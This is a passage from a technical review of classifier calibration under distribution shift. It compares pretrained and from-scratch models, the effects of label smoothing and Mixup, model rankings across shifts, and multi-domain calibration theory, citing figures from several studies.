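| iCam (wildlife cameras) | 182 | New locations |
| Camelyon (tissue slides) | 2 | New hospitals with different staining |
| CXR (chest X-rays) | 2 | New scanners and patient population |
| RETINA (eye disease) | 5 | New countries and equipment |
| EMBED (breast density) | 4 | New mammography scanners |
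| DomainNet | 345 | Drawings, paintings and graphics instead of photographs |

They trained 420 models. Of these, 240 started from random weights and covered six designs, from the small MobileNet to ViT-B. The other 180 started from foundation models, which are large networks pretrained for general use. These were DINOv2 and MAE, which learn from images without labels, and CLIP and SigLIP, which learn to match images with text. For the four medical tasks, they added BioMedCLIP, pretrained on 15 million biomedical images and their captions. They trained every model with five losses, including one with label smoothing, and tested ten ways of adjusting confidence afterwards.

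The fine-tuned foundation models were consistently better calibrated than the models trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted data. Their advantage was clear even compared with from-scratch models corrected by one of the strongest methods in the study. This method gives each image its own temperature and is fitted partly on photographs of textures unrelated to the task.

The improvement was clearest in the Brier score, which also rewards accuracy, and the foundation models were more accurate. It also appeared in ECE. Like Naganuma and colleagues, Roschewitz and colleagues don't separate how much of the improvement came from higher accuracy and how much from more responsive confidence.

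### Separating pretraining from size

Most of the foundation models were larger than most of the networks trained from scratch, so size might have caused their better calibration. Roschewitz and colleagues found that calibration tended to get worse with size among the models trained from scratch, whereas it should have improved if size explained the foundation models' advantage. They also compared two ViT-B networks of the same size, one trained from scratch and one that started from DINOv2's weights, and found that the pretrained one was better calibrated.

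The comparison between the two ViT-Bs is stronger evidence than the trend with size, because the models in that trend also differ in architecture. The largest from-scratch model was a ViT, which needs a lot of training data, and Living17 has fewer than 38,000 training images. A ViT-B trained on so few images may be poorly calibrated because of its architecture, and it probably gains more from pretraining than a ResNet would. Comparing a pretrained ResNet-50 with one trained from scratch would show how much the benefit depends on architecture.

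Larger networks were worse calibrated when they started from random weights and better calibrated when they were pretrained, so size seems to have had opposite effects in the two studies. The first result agrees with Guo and colleagues' finding that deeper and wider ResNets were more overconfident, and the second with Dan and Roth's results for BERT. One explanation is that a large network trained on a modest dataset uses its extra capacity to fit the training examples more confidently, while pretraining lets it use that capacity to recognise more of the new images. Scale would then help mainly in combination with pretraining, though not reliably, since the largest pretrained BiT model in Pinto and colleagues' tests had a higher ECE on sketches than the smallest.

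### Why more pretraining sometimes has no effect

Minderer and colleagues found that the amount of pretraining data had no consistent effect on the calibration of BiT models, which seems to contradict these results. The most likely reason is that they tested this only on clean ImageNet images, and Pinto and colleagues found that pretraining had a large benefit only when the test images were shifted.

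A study of satellite images shows the same contrast in very different data. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, and trained a simple classifier on top of each. Eight encoders had been pretrained on satellite or aerial images and seven on ordinary photographs. The last used random filters and had no pretraining. The team then added artificial clouds, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images. These are averages over four datasets, with the corruption at the third of five levels:

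| Pretraining | Accuracy, clean | ECE, clean | ECE, clouds | ECE, noise | ECE, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9 | 3.9 | 65 | 92 | 17 |
| Satellite or aerial images | 84.7 | 3.4 | 40 | 69 | 17 |
| Ordinary photographs | 83.9 | 3.8 | 24 | 43 | 7 |

On clean images, the encoder without pretraining was about as well calibrated as the pretrained ones, although it was 10 points less accurate. Under clouds and noise, its ECE was far higher than theirs, so testing only on clean images would have missed pretraining's effect on calibration.

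Higher accuracy can't explain all of the pretrained encoders' advantage under noise. The 16 encoders averaged 15% accuracy, so the seven pretrained on photographs could have averaged at most 34%, even if all the others had scored zero. Their ECE was 49 points lower than that of the encoder without pretraining, so at least 15 points of the difference must have come from lower confidence. This is some of the clearest evidence that pretraining can make confidence itself respond better to a shift. However, random filters are a much weaker baseline than a full network trained from scratch, and these seven encoders' ECE of 43 points is still very poor.

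Two findings weaken the explanation that the BiT result arose because some pretraining helps but more adds nothing. The smallest pretraining dataset for BiT was ImageNet, which was also the test task, so models trained on it had no extra pretraining. The comparison therefore included models with and without extra pretraining, and their ECE on clean images barely differed. Under shift, Naganuma and colleagues found that more data helped among models that were all pretrained.

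Temperature scaling might also hide a benefit of pretraining, since it removes a model's general overconfidence. This could explain part of the disagreement about familiar data, because Hendrycks and colleagues' main results were unscaled. But Minderer and colleagues saw no consistent effect of pretraining data before scaling either, and under shift, scaling does little to close the gap between models. In Lehmann and colleagues' tests with clouds, scaling raised the average ECE from 40.0 to 40.3 points for the satellite encoders and from 24.1 to 25.1 for those pretrained on photographs. It raised the ECE of the encoder without pretraining by 0.1 points. Hekler and colleagues likewise found that recent models kept a lower ECE than older ones after recalibration, even under severe shift, although recalibration sometimes made the recent models' calibration worse.

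The difference between clean and shifted test data is thus the better-supported explanation, but it doesn't account for why pretraining also helped on familiar data in two of the studies. The amount of labelled data may be the reason. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images and ImageNet has about 1.3 million, so a network trained from scratch is more likely to overfit CIFAR-100 and become overconfident. Most of Roschewitz and colleagues' datasets are also much smaller than ImageNet. None of these studies tested this by training the same networks, with and without pretraining, on different amounts of labelled data.

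### Whether the shifted images were new

Pretraining may help under shift partly because the pretraining data already include images like those in the test. A collection of hundreds of millions of web images contains many sketches, paintings and clip art images. For a classifier pretrained on such data and fine-tuned on photographs, sketches are new only relative to the fine-tuning data. Good calibration on sketches would then show that broad pretraining is useful, but not that the classifier can recognise unfamiliar data.

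Naganuma and colleagues left out models pretrained on LAION, a web collection of billions of images, because it might contain the test images. They also excluded CLIP from their main results because such collections include pictures similar to DomainNet's sketches. In a separate test of three CLIP models without fine-tuning, those with larger image networks were worse calibrated, although their accuracy was close to that of the other models. Broad pretraining data alone evidently don't guarantee good calibration, but three models with different designs are too few to establish a trend with size.

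Overlap between pretraining and test data is a bigger concern in parts of Roschewitz and colleagues' comparison. Living17 and Entity30 consist of ImageNet photographs, and MAE was pretrained on ImageNet. MAE had therefore already trained on images of the subtypes in the shifted test sets, though without labels, while the networks trained from scratch had not. The same concern applies to DomainNet for CLIP and SigLIP, which were pretrained on web images.

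The medical tasks are better evidence because general web collections probably contain few mammograms, and even fewer labelled by scanner model. BioMedCLIP may have been pretrained on similar images from published papers, but the other four foundation models were built for general use. Fine-tuned foundation models were better calibrated on these tasks too, so overlap with the pretraining data is unlikely to explain the whole benefit.

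The satellite study suggests that pretraining on similar images does not necessarily improve calibration under shift. On corrupted satellite images, encoders pretrained on satellite images had a higher average ECE than encoders pretrained on photographs, at every level of all three corruptions. At the third level of clouds, this was still true when every encoder received the same three colour channels (44 points for the satellite encoders against 25 for the photograph encoders).

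Lehmann and colleagues found that corrupting an image changed its internal representation less in the satellite encoders than in the photograph encoders, which may be why the classifier on top lowered its confidence less. On images whose representation changed more than most, about 14% of the satellite encoders' predictions were wrong and highly confident, compared with 6% for the photograph encoders. This pattern is only a correlation, and one satellite encoder, Panopticon, did not fit it. Its representations changed little, but it made the fewest such errors.

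Pretraining on photographs often includes blurring and recolouring the images, while pretraining on satellite images mostly uses cropping, flipping and masking. The photograph encoders may therefore have been trained on more damaged images, though not on more satellite images. The two groups also differ in architecture and size, so we can't tell from this study which factor mattered.

A direct test would remove a style, such as sketches, from the pretraining data, fine-tune on photographs, and measure calibration on the removed style. Hendrycks and colleagues came closest when they removed Tiny ImageNet's categories from the pretraining data and found that pretraining still halved the calibration error. This shows that category overlap is not the only reason pretraining improves calibration on familiar data. It does not settle the question for shifted data, because the test images came from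 the same source as the fine-tuning images.

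## Underconfident models and label smoothing under shift

A model that is underconfident on familiar data can become better calibrated when the data change. Accuracy usually falls further than confidence under shift, which moves models towards overconfidence. In an underconfident model, this at first offsets the underconfidence, so calibration error shrinks even though the model's confidence tracks its accuracy no better than before.

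### A worked example

Suppose two models are both right 85% of the time on familiar data. One has a mean confidence of 76%, so its signed gap (confidence minus accuracy) is −9 points. The other has a mean confidence of 85% and a gap of zero. On new data, both lose 20 points of accuracy and 8 points of confidence, so each gap rises by 12 points, to +3 for the cautious model and +12 for the calibrated one. The cautious model now looks better calibrated, with a gap a quarter the size of the other's, although the shift changed both models' confidence by the same amount.

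The comparison depends on how strong the shift is:

| Rise in the gap | Gap of the cautious model | Gap of the calibrated model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −9 | 0 |
| 4.5 | −4.5 | +4.5 |
| 9 | 0 | +9 |
| 12 | +3 | +12 |
| 18 | +9 | +18 |
| 30 | +21 | +30 |

The model that starts out underconfident is better calibrated than the other model only when the gap rises by more than 4.5 points, half its starting offset. Under milder shifts it is worse calibrated. Under severe shifts it is still badly overconfident, though by 9 points less than the other model.

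Comparing how much each model's calibration worsened exaggerates the difference between them. When confidence minus accuracy rises by 18 points in both models, the underconfident model goes from 9 points too low to 9 points too high, so the size of its error doesn't change. The calibrated model's error grows by 18 points. The underconfident model therefore looks 18 points more robust, although its confidence was only 9 points lower relative to accuracy before the shift.

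### Recent models on ImageNet

Hekler and colleagues found this pattern in three recent image models: ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, a transformer pretrained to predict hidden parts of images. They compared these with three older ones, ResNet-50, ViT and Swin. On clean ImageNet images, the recent models were more accurate but tended to be underconfident, and ConvNeXt's ECE was higher than ViT's. On ImageNetV2, the recent models' ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points, while the older models' rose by 1.6 to 5.1. The recent models' ECE also fell as the corruptions in ImageNet-C became more severe, even though their accuracy dropped.

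The ImageNetV2 figures are consistent with a difference in initial calibration. If the recent models were underconfident on both test sets and the older ones overconfident, the size of each change in ECE equals the rise in the signed gap (confidence minus accuracy). That rise was 2.2 to 3.7 points in the recent models, within the older models' range of 1.6 to 5.1. On this dataset, there is no sign that the recent models' confidence tracked the drop in accuracy any better. Hekler and colleagues also attribute the falling ECE to initial underconfidence that the shift partly offsets.

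Temperature scaling can worsen an underconfident model's calibration under shift. Fitting a temperature on clean images raises the model's confidence, which removes the underconfidence that was offsetting the effect of the shift. For EVA, this increased ECE by 1.8 and 3.4 points at high levels of corruption. It raised ECE even on ImageNetV2, where the shift is mild.

A pretrained Swin-B tested by Pinto and colleagues may also have been underconfident on clean images. Its ECE fell from 8.5 points on clean images to 2.1 on ImageNet-R, but was 8.6 on the much harder ImageNet-A. This would happen if the model went from strongly underconfident to strongly overconfident, but ECE alone can't confirm that because it doesn't distinguish between the two.

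### Label smoothing in text classifiers

Label smoothing trains a model to be less confident. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) reported that it can reduce ECE without temperature scaling, in one case to 3.5 points. This helps when ordinary training leaves a network overconfident on in-distribution data. BERT and RoBERTa were already close to calibrated on such data, so smoothing makes them underconfident.

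Desai and Durrett fine-tuned both models with and without smoothing of 0.1. Each cell in the two ECE columns below gives the result of ordinary training, then of smoothing. The last column is a prediction of the shifted gap, on the assumption that smoothing lowers the signed gap by the same amount on familiar and shifted data:

| Model and datasets | ECE, in-distribution | ECE, shifted | Predicted shifted gap |
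|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI to MNLI | 2.54 → 7.12 | 7.03 → 3.74 | −2.6 |
| BERT, QQP to TwitterPPDB | 2.71 → 6.33 | 8.51 → 6.30 | −0.5 |
| BERT, SWAG to HellaSWAG | 2.49 → 10.01 | 12.62 → 5.73 | +0.1 |
| RoBERTa, SNLI to MNLI | 1.93 → 6.38 | 3.62 → 4.50 | −4.7 |
| RoBERTa, QQP to TwitterPPDB | 2.33 → 6.11 | 9.55 → 8.91 | +1.1 |
| RoBERTa, SWAG to HellaSWAG | 1.76 → 8.81 | 11.93 → 2.14 | +1.4 |

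Label smoothing raised ECE on familiar data in all six cases and lowered it on shifted data in five. For RoBERTa on SWAG, smoothing moved the gap between confidence and accuracy from about +1.8 to about −8.8, a drop of 10.6 points. Subtracting 10.6 from the 11.9 points of overconfidence on HellaSWAG predicts a gap of +1.4, and the actual ECE was 2.14. The same calculation explains the exception, RoBERTa trained on MNLI. The shift produced only 3.6 points of overconfidence there, so subtracting smoothing's 8.3-point drop leaves the model underconfident by nearly 5 points.

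The prediction is rough because it treats all of the ECE as overconfidence before smoothing, and all of the ECE on familiar data as underconfidence afterwards. It also fails in places, such as on TwitterPPDB, where it puts the gap near zero for both models but their ECE was still 6.3 and 8.9 points. Either smoothing changed confidence less on the tweets, or calibration errors in different bins cancelled in the gap but not in the ECE. Chen and colleagues' T5 results support a nearly constant offset more directly, since smoothing lowered the model's signed gap by similar amounts on MNLI and HANS.

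Whether smoothing is worthwhile depends on how much of the data has shifted. For RoBERTa, smoothing raised ECE by 7.1 points on SWAG and lowered it by 9.8 on HellaSWAG. If the two changes are weighted by each dataset's share of the questions, smoothing lowers average ECE only when more than about 42% of the questions come from HellaSWAG. Temperature scaling an ordinary model is often the better choice. It reduced ECE on familiar data to about 1 point or less, and on MNLI it gave RoBERTa an ECE of 1.46, compared with 4.50 for the smoothed version. Smoothing had a large advantage over temperature scaling only on HellaSWAG, where accuracy fell by more than 40 points.

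### How smoothing can hide the effect of size

In Dan and Roth's experiment with BERT models of different sizes, label smoothing removed the advantage of the larger models on shifted data. Each cell again gives the ordinary model, then the smoothed one:

| Layers / width | MNLI accuracy | MNLI ECE | TwitterPPDB ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 / 128 | 47.73 → 56.57 | 19.64 → 3.65 | 8.89 → 5.07 |
| 4 / 256 | 56.57 → 61.83 | 15.61 → 6.17 | 10.03 → 5.28 |
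| 4 / 512 | 57.61 → 63.91 | 14.55 → 6.82 | 9.01 → 6.32 |
| 8 / 512 | 63.13 → 66.76 | 15.43 → 6.91 | 8.84 → 5.37 |
| 12 / 768 (BERT-base) | 69.88 → 71.35 | 7.25 → 4.98 | 7.59 → 7.06 |

The smallest model's ECE on MNLI was 12 points higher than BERT-base's with ordinary training, but more than a point lower with label smoothing. With smoothing, BERT-base also had the highest ECE of the five models on TwitterPPDB. Smoothing lowered ECE on MNLI most for the small models because they were the most overconfident.

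Smoothing changed the gap between confidence and accuracy partly by raising accuracy. The smallest model's accuracy on MNLI rose by 8.8 points, which by itself shrinks an overconfident model's gap by the same amount. If the ordinary model was overconfident throughout, smoothing also lowered its mean confidence by 7 to 15 points, so higher accuracy accounts for roughly two fifths to just over half of the change in the gap. Such a large accuracy gain from smoothing is unusual, and the smoothed model's accuracy is identical to the ordinary accuracy of the next larger model, so it could be a copying error. But the other small models gained 4 to 6 points, which makes a real effect plausible.

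The smoothed small model had a confidence offset that happened to suit this shift, but it still got more than 40% of the questions wrong. With temperature scaling and no smoothing, the smallest model was still far worse calibrated on MNLI than BERT-base, so the smoothed model's result doesn't show that small models detect unfamiliar text as well as large ones. On familiar data, Dan and Roth found that smoothing gave worse calibration than temperature scaling at every size.

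### What makes a model underconfident

Label smoothing has a similar effect in image models. The only strongly underconfident family in Minderer and colleagues' comparison was EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, which was also the only one trained with label smoothing. These are convolutional networks that learn partly from labels produced by another network. Their ECE fell as corruption became more severe. Minderer and colleagues describe such models as "simply biased towards a high level of distribution shift", since they are poorly calibrated when the shift is weak or absent.

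Mixup, a form of data augmentation, can also make models underconfident. It blends two training images and their labels in the same proportions, so a training target might be 70% cat and 30% dog. Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration*, found that Wide ResNets trained with Mixup were underconfident on CIFAR-100, while those trained without it were not. Ensembles of Mixup networks were even more underconfident, because averaging predictions that disagree lowers confidence further. Label smoothing also harmed the calibration of ensembles, especially at smoothing values of 0.2 or more. On corrupted images, the Mixup ensembles kept a low ECE. Wen and colleagues explain this by the general drift towards overconfidence, which offsets the underconfidence.

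Roschewitz and colleagues combined label smoothing with entropy regularisation, which penalises a network for concentrating its probability on one answer. Without adjustment after training, this combination gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of their eight tasks for networks trained from scratch. On Living17 and Entity30, it halved the ECE of ordinary training. Neither method was as consistent on its own. The combination was also best on six of the eight tasks for fine-tuned foundation models, though it often worsened calibration on unshifted data.

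The cause is less clear for ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT. Hekler and colleagues suggest design, pretraining data, augmentation and regularisation, but did not test them separately. Pretraining alone is probably not enough, because their ViT had also trained on the larger ImageNet collection and had a much lower ECE than ConvNeXt. Label smoothing and Mixup are plausible causes for ConvNeXt, since *A ConvNet for the 2020s* includes both in its training recipe. Fine-tuning also matters, because ECE no longer fell when Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ConvNeXt and BEiT on skin lesions.

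### Removing the starting gap

Fitting a temperature on familiar data and reusing it on the shifted data removes each model's initial gap between confidence and accuracy, so an advantage that came only from underconfidence should disappear. When a study reports signed gaps, comparing how much they change under shift is simpler because it needs no temperature scaling.

Minderer and colleagues trained EfficientNet-B4 on ImageNet with different amounts of label smoothing and tested it on ImageNet-C. Before temperature scaling, some smoothing gave the lowest ECE at every corruption severity, though the best amount depended on the severity. After scaling, the model trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every severity. ResNets behaved similarly. Scaling also made EfficientNet-NoisyStudent's ECE rise with corruption severity, as ECE did in the other model families. In Roschewitz and colleagues'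 experiments, no training loss consistently beat the standard one after the models were recalibrated.

Desai and Durrett's results can't settle the question for text, because temperature scaling failed to remove the starting gap in their smoothed models. Scaling should have made these underconfident models more confident, but it raised their ECE on familiar data to between 8.2 and 11.4 points, possibly because the temperature was fitted to the smoothed labels. On SNLI, these labels assign 90% probability to the right answer and 5% to each wrong one. RoBERTa was 91.2% accurate, so matching the labels would give it a mean confidence of 0.912 × 90 + 0.088 × 5 = 82.5%. That is 8.7 points too low, in line with its ECE of 8.70 after scaling. The same calculation comes within half a point of the other SNLI and QQP results, but falls nearly 4 points short on SWAG.

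Soft labels can nevertheless do more than shift confidence by a constant. Wen and colleagues applied Mixup only to classes on which the model was overconfident, and combined it with other augmentation and a form of ensembling that takes little extra compute. On CIFAR-100, this lowered ECE from 2.96 to 2.35 points on clean images and from 7.1 to 4.4 on corrupted ones. Accuracy on the corrupted images rose by 1.6 points, which could explain some of the improvement but probably not all. Ordinary Mixup gave a similar ECE on corrupted images, 4.8 points, but raised ECE on clean images to 4.19.

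Removing the initial gap between confidence and accuracy can also help a model that starts out overconfident. Vishniakov and colleagues compared overconfident CLIP models with slightly underconfident ConvNeXt and ViT models. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) found that, after temperature scaling on half of ImageNet's validation images, CLIP models were better calibrated than the others on both familiar and shifted data. Scaling lowered their calibration error even on ImageNet-A, where it had raised the error of underconfident models. The comparison is not entirely fair, because CLIP had never trained on ImageNet's labels, so the data used to fit its temperature were not in-distribution in the same sense as for the other models.

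Many pretrained image models keep their calibration advantage after recalibration, unlike models trained with label smoothing. ViT and MLP-Mixer did so in Minderer and colleagues' comparison, as did the recent models in Hekler and colleagues' tests. Initial underconfidence therefore can't fully explain the recent models' good calibration under severe shift, although it could explain the fall in ECE on ImageNetV2. The gap between their confidence and accuracy must also have grown less under severe shift, and without figures for mean confidence we can't tell how much of that came from higher accuracy.

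## Whether calibration on familiar data predicts calibration under shift

Developers usually have to choose a model by testing candidates on labelled data similar to the training data, because they have no labels from deployment. For calibration, this works only if the models that are best calibrated on familiar data are also best calibrated under shift. Models that are underconfident on familiar data can be exceptions, because a mild shift can improve their calibration. For other models, two of the largest studies seem to disagree about whether the pattern holds.

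Minderer and colleagues found that the models that were Pareto-optimal on clean ImageNet images remained so on three shifted datasets, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. A model is Pareto-optimal if no other model beats it on both accuracy and calibration. On the shifted datasets, more accurate models also tended to be better calibrated.

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared methods of improving calibration and found that gains on familiar data often disappear under shift. With temperature scaling, for example, ECE was low under mild corruption but rose steeply as the corruption became more severe.

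### Comparing models and comparing methods

Both findings can be right, because Minderer and colleagues compared different models, while Ovadia and colleagues compared ways of adjusting similar ones. Under shift, a model's signed gap is its starting gap plus the rise that the shift causes. A test on familiar data measures only the starting gap, which is also mostly what an adjustment such as temperature scaling changes. Different models also vary in accuracy, and a model that is more accurate on familiar images often loses less accuracy on new ones, so its gap rises less.

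The spread of the starting gaps matters too. Suppose that, across a set of overconfident models, the starting gap is unrelated to the rise. The correlation between the starting gap and the shifted gap is then

$$r = \frac{s_g}{\sqrt{s_g^2 + s_r^2}}$$

where $s_g$ and $s_r$ are the standard deviations of the starting gap and the rise. If both are 5 points, the correlation is 0.71. If recalibration shrinks the spread of the starting gaps to 1 point, the correlation drops to 0.20, although the shift affects the models just as before.

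Minderer and colleagues' result is also weaker evidence than it first appears that ECE on clean images predicts ECE under shift. The most accurate model in a set is always Pareto-optimal, however badly calibrated it is, so the result partly reflects accuracy carrying over. In most families, size also affected ECE in opposite directions on clean and heavily corrupted images, so choosing within a family by clean ECE alone would often have picked the wrong model for severe corruption.

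A test on medical images supports Ovadia and colleagues. In *MVC-Bench*, Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues (2026) adapted CLIP-style models to retinal photographs, tissue slides and chest X-rays. They ranked seven calibration methods, including ordinary training, label smoothing and temperature scaling, by ECE on familiar data and again on datasets from elsewhere. The correlation between the two rankings averaged −0.06 across 30 comparisons. It was negative in 17 and positive in 13, but never both positive and statistically significant. With only seven methods, a single correlation must be very high to reach significance, so the near-zero average is more informative.

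Their new calibration method shows the same loss. On familiar data, it had a lower ECE than each competing method in at least 10 of 12 settings. Under shift, its ECE was lower in 6 to 9 of the 12, depending on the competing method, and none of the differences was significant.

### An example with six text models

Dan and Roth's results for five sizes of BERT and for ALBERT are a convenient small example. The table ranks the six models on SNLI, the familiar data, and on MNLI, the shifted data. Rank 1 is the highest accuracy or the lowest ECE:

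| Layers / width | SNLI accuracy | SNLI ECE | MNLI ECE | Squared difference between ECE ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 / 768 (BERT-base) | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| ALBERT | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 / 512 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 / 512 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 / 256 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 / 128 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 16 |

The squared differences add up to 26. Spearman's rank correlation is then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 26}{6 \times 35} = 0.26$$

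Accuracy on SNLI predicts the order on MNLI much better. Only two neighbouring models change places, so the sum is 2 and the correlation is 0.94. The same calculation for the other shift, and for the models after temperature scaling, gives these correlations with shifted ECE:

| Ranking on familiar data | SNLI to MNLI | QQP to TwitterPPDB |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Accuracy | 0.94 | 0.66 |
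| ECE, with temperature scaling | −0.26 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy, with temperature scaling | 1.00 | 0.66 |

After temperature scaling, the models' ECE differed by at most 0.6 points on SNLI, the familiar data, but still ranged from 4.1 to 18.3 points on MNLI. The differences on SNLI are so small that the models' ranking there is mostly noise. On the question and tweet datasets, where accuracy differed less under shift, neither measure was clearly the better predictor.

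Six models are too few to support firm conclusions, however. Without the smallest model, the first correlation would be 0.80 instead of 0.26. Two of the models differ by only 0.01 points of ECE on SNLI, and swapping their ranks would lower the correlation from 0.26 to 0.14. About a third of random orderings of six models would give a correlation of 0.26 or more. A correlation of 0.94 is much less likely to arise by chance, but five of the six models belong to one family whose accuracy on SNLI rises steadily with size. The result is therefore close to a single comparison of large models with small ones.

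### Trading one kind of calibration for another

Some adjustments improve calibration under shift but worsen it on familiar data. Roschewitz and colleagues found this pattern on five of their eight image tasks: the two with new subtypes of familiar categories, and those with tissue slides, chest X-rays and retinal photographs. It was most striking for the methods fitted partly on unrelated photographs of textures, which gave the lowest calibration error under shift for single models but sometimes a much higher error on familiar images.

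One of the most consistent of these methods was ordinary temperature scaling with textures added to the held-out set, about one for every ten task images. A single temperature applies to all images, so it can't lower confidence only on unfamiliar ones. The textures probably raise the temperature, which lowers confidence on every image. The method would then work much like label smoothing and, like it, worsen calibration when there is no shift. The tradeoff was often worthwhile, since for fine-tuned foundation models this method gave the best average of familiar and shifted calibration on six of the eight tasks.

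The study's fine-tuned foundation models were better calibrated on both familiar and shifted images, so changing the model had a different effect from changing the adjustment. The contrast between Minderer and colleagues' result and Ovadia and colleagues' therefore also appears within one set of experiments.

### Satellite images

In August 2026, Lehmann and colleagues ranked 16 encoders by calibration on clean images, and again under clouds, sensor noise and motion blur, each at five levels of severity. They found that the ranking on clean images does not necessarily hold under shift.

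They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that stay in the same order minus the share that switch. These are the results for clouds at the third level:

| Ranking on clean images | Ranking under clouds | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Accuracy | 0.39 | 70% |
| Accuracy | ECE | 0.27 | 64% |
| ECE | ECE | 0.07 | 54% |

When two encoders were compared, the one with the lower ECE on clean images also had the lower ECE on shifted images only slightly more often than chance. Clean accuracy predicted ECE under shift somewhat better, but 16 encoders are too few to be sure of the difference. The more reliable finding is that the clean and shifted rankings agreed less as severity increased, under all three kinds of corruption.

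The encoders ranked similarly by ECE at the third and fifth levels of cloud (τ = 0.72). Developers could therefore have learned a good deal about calibration under heavy clouds by testing with moderate clouds, but less about calibration under other kinds of damage. Swin-T was the best calibrated encoder under clouds from the second level onwards, but it was only average under motion blur, where its ECE at the third level was 9 points, compared with 4 for ViT-L.

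Accuracy rankings could also break down under sensor noise, where τ between clean and shifted accuracy was 0.05 at the third level and −0.13 at the fifth. The team found similar instability in segmentation, where a model labels every pixel of an image. With noise at the third level, τ for ECE fell to about 0.05, and the accuracy ranking deteriorated nearly as much.

Calibration rankings changed even without any corruption. The team compared rankings from final classifiers trained on 1% of the available data with rankings from classifiers trained on 75%. τ was 0.75 between the two accuracy rankings but only 0.28 between the two ECE rankings. An ECE ranking can therefore depend on training details unrelated to the test images.

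These results differ from Minderer and colleagues' partly because the encoders were so similar on clean images, whereas their models ranged from AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to large ViTs. The corruptions were also severe, and clouds at the third level cut average accuracy from 84% to 34%. Minderer and colleagues also judged accuracy and ECE together, which is an easier test to pass than keeping the same order on ECE alone.

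Lehmann and colleagues found a trade-off like the one in Roschewitz and colleagues' experiments. Replacing the final classifier with a Gaussian process, a model that represents uncertainty about the function it has learned, roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud but raised it from about 3.6 to 10.8 points on clean images.

### Calibration in several places at once

Testing calibration separately in several domains, such as hospitals or countries, gives more information than one pooled test. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of patients to whom a classifier assigns a 90% probability of illness. In one hospital 85% of them are ill, and in another 95%. If each hospital contributes the same number of these patients, 90% of the pooled group is ill and the classifier appears perfectly calibrated. The difference between the hospitals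 suggests that the classifier relies on a cue whose link to illness varies from one hospital to another, such as the marks that technicians put on X-rays.

Calibration in every domain requires that

$$P(Y = 1 \mid f(X) = p,\; E = e) = p$$

for every probability $p$ that the classifier gives and every domain $e$. Here $Y = 1$ means that the patient is ill, $f(X)$ is the predicted probability of illness, and $E$ is the domain. A classifier that meets this condition is invariant across those domains, meaning that a given output always corresponds to the same rate of illness. It is then also calibrated on any mixture of the domains, for example a clinic whose patients resemble a blend of those in the training hospitals.

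Wald and colleagues' main theorem goes beyond mixtures to a linear classifier whose features follow normal distributions. Some features are stable, meaning they relate to the illness in the same way in every domain, while $d$ unstable features relate to it differently across domains. If the classifier is calibrated in more than $2d$ sufficiently varied domains, it must give the unstable features zero weight. Roughly, each domain adds a condition on those weights, and with enough domains only zero satisfies them all. Since the classifier then uses only stable features, it is also calibrated in every new domain of the same kind.

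The theorem's conditions are demanding. Ten unstable features would require at least 21 domains, but the WILDS tissue-slide dataset has only five, one per hospital. The theorem also assumes exact calibration, unlimited data and an illness that is equally common everywhere. Neural networks are not linear in their inputs, and Wald and colleagues describe the theory more as a motivation than as a full justification.

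Their experiments suggest that the idea is still useful, but mainly for predicting accuracy. They trained 300 models to classify coloured digits, then reversed the link between colour and digit in the test data. Average ECE over the training domains had a correlation of −0.92 with accuracy on the reversed data, so models that were better calibrated across the training domains tended to be more accurate after the reversal. On the tissue slides, they fine-tuned a network with a penalty on calibration error in each training hospital. This raised its accuracy in a new hospital from 66.7% to 75.8%, although the original network's results varied widely between runs. Higher accuracy should help calibration in the new hospital, but it doesn't show that the network was well calibrated there.

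Gong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift*, studied calibration in a new domain directly. They assumed that the images change but that the right answer for a given image doesn't. Let $w(x)$ be how much more common an image $x$ is in the new domain than in the data used for calibration, and let $L$ be the loss that temperature scaling minimises. The average losses in the two places then differ by at most

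$$\sqrt{\text{Var}(w)\;\mathbb{E}[L^2]}$$

where the variance and the average are over the calibration data. If half of these images are 1.5 times as common in the new domain and the other half are 0.5 times as common, the variance of $w$ is 0.25. If the new domain contains only the kind of image that makes up a tenth of the calibration data, the variance is 9. If it contains images that the calibration data could never include, the formula gives no guarantee at all.

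This is a reason to calibrate on varied data, which are more likely to overlap with the data the model later receives. Gong and colleagues grouped images from several domains by their features, fitted a temperature to each group, and gave each new image the temperature of the nearest group. On OfficeHome, their approach had an ECE 8.9 points lower than methods that calibrate on a single source domain using unlabelled images from the new domain.

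### Estimating the gap without labels

Developers often have plenty of unlabelled data from the new setting. They can compute mean confidence without labels, so they would only need an estimate of accuracy to estimate the signed gap between the two. One way to estimate accuracy is to compare the answers of several models.

*Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) uses the rate at which two separately trained networks disagree to estimate their error rate. The estimate is accurate if the networks are calibrated as a group. On CIFAR-100, networks trained on different data had an error rate of 68.2%, disagreed on 69.8% of the images, and had an ECE of 5.0 points. Networks that differed only in their starting weights had nearly the same error rate, 68.1%, but disagreed on only 59.5% of the images and had an ECE of 14.0 points.

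*A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) reports that calibration worsens as networks disagree more, and is even worse under shift. Estimating a model's error from disagreement between networks is therefore least reliable in the cases where developers most need the estimate. Checking whether the networks are calibrated requires labels, and anyone who has labels can measure the error rate directly.

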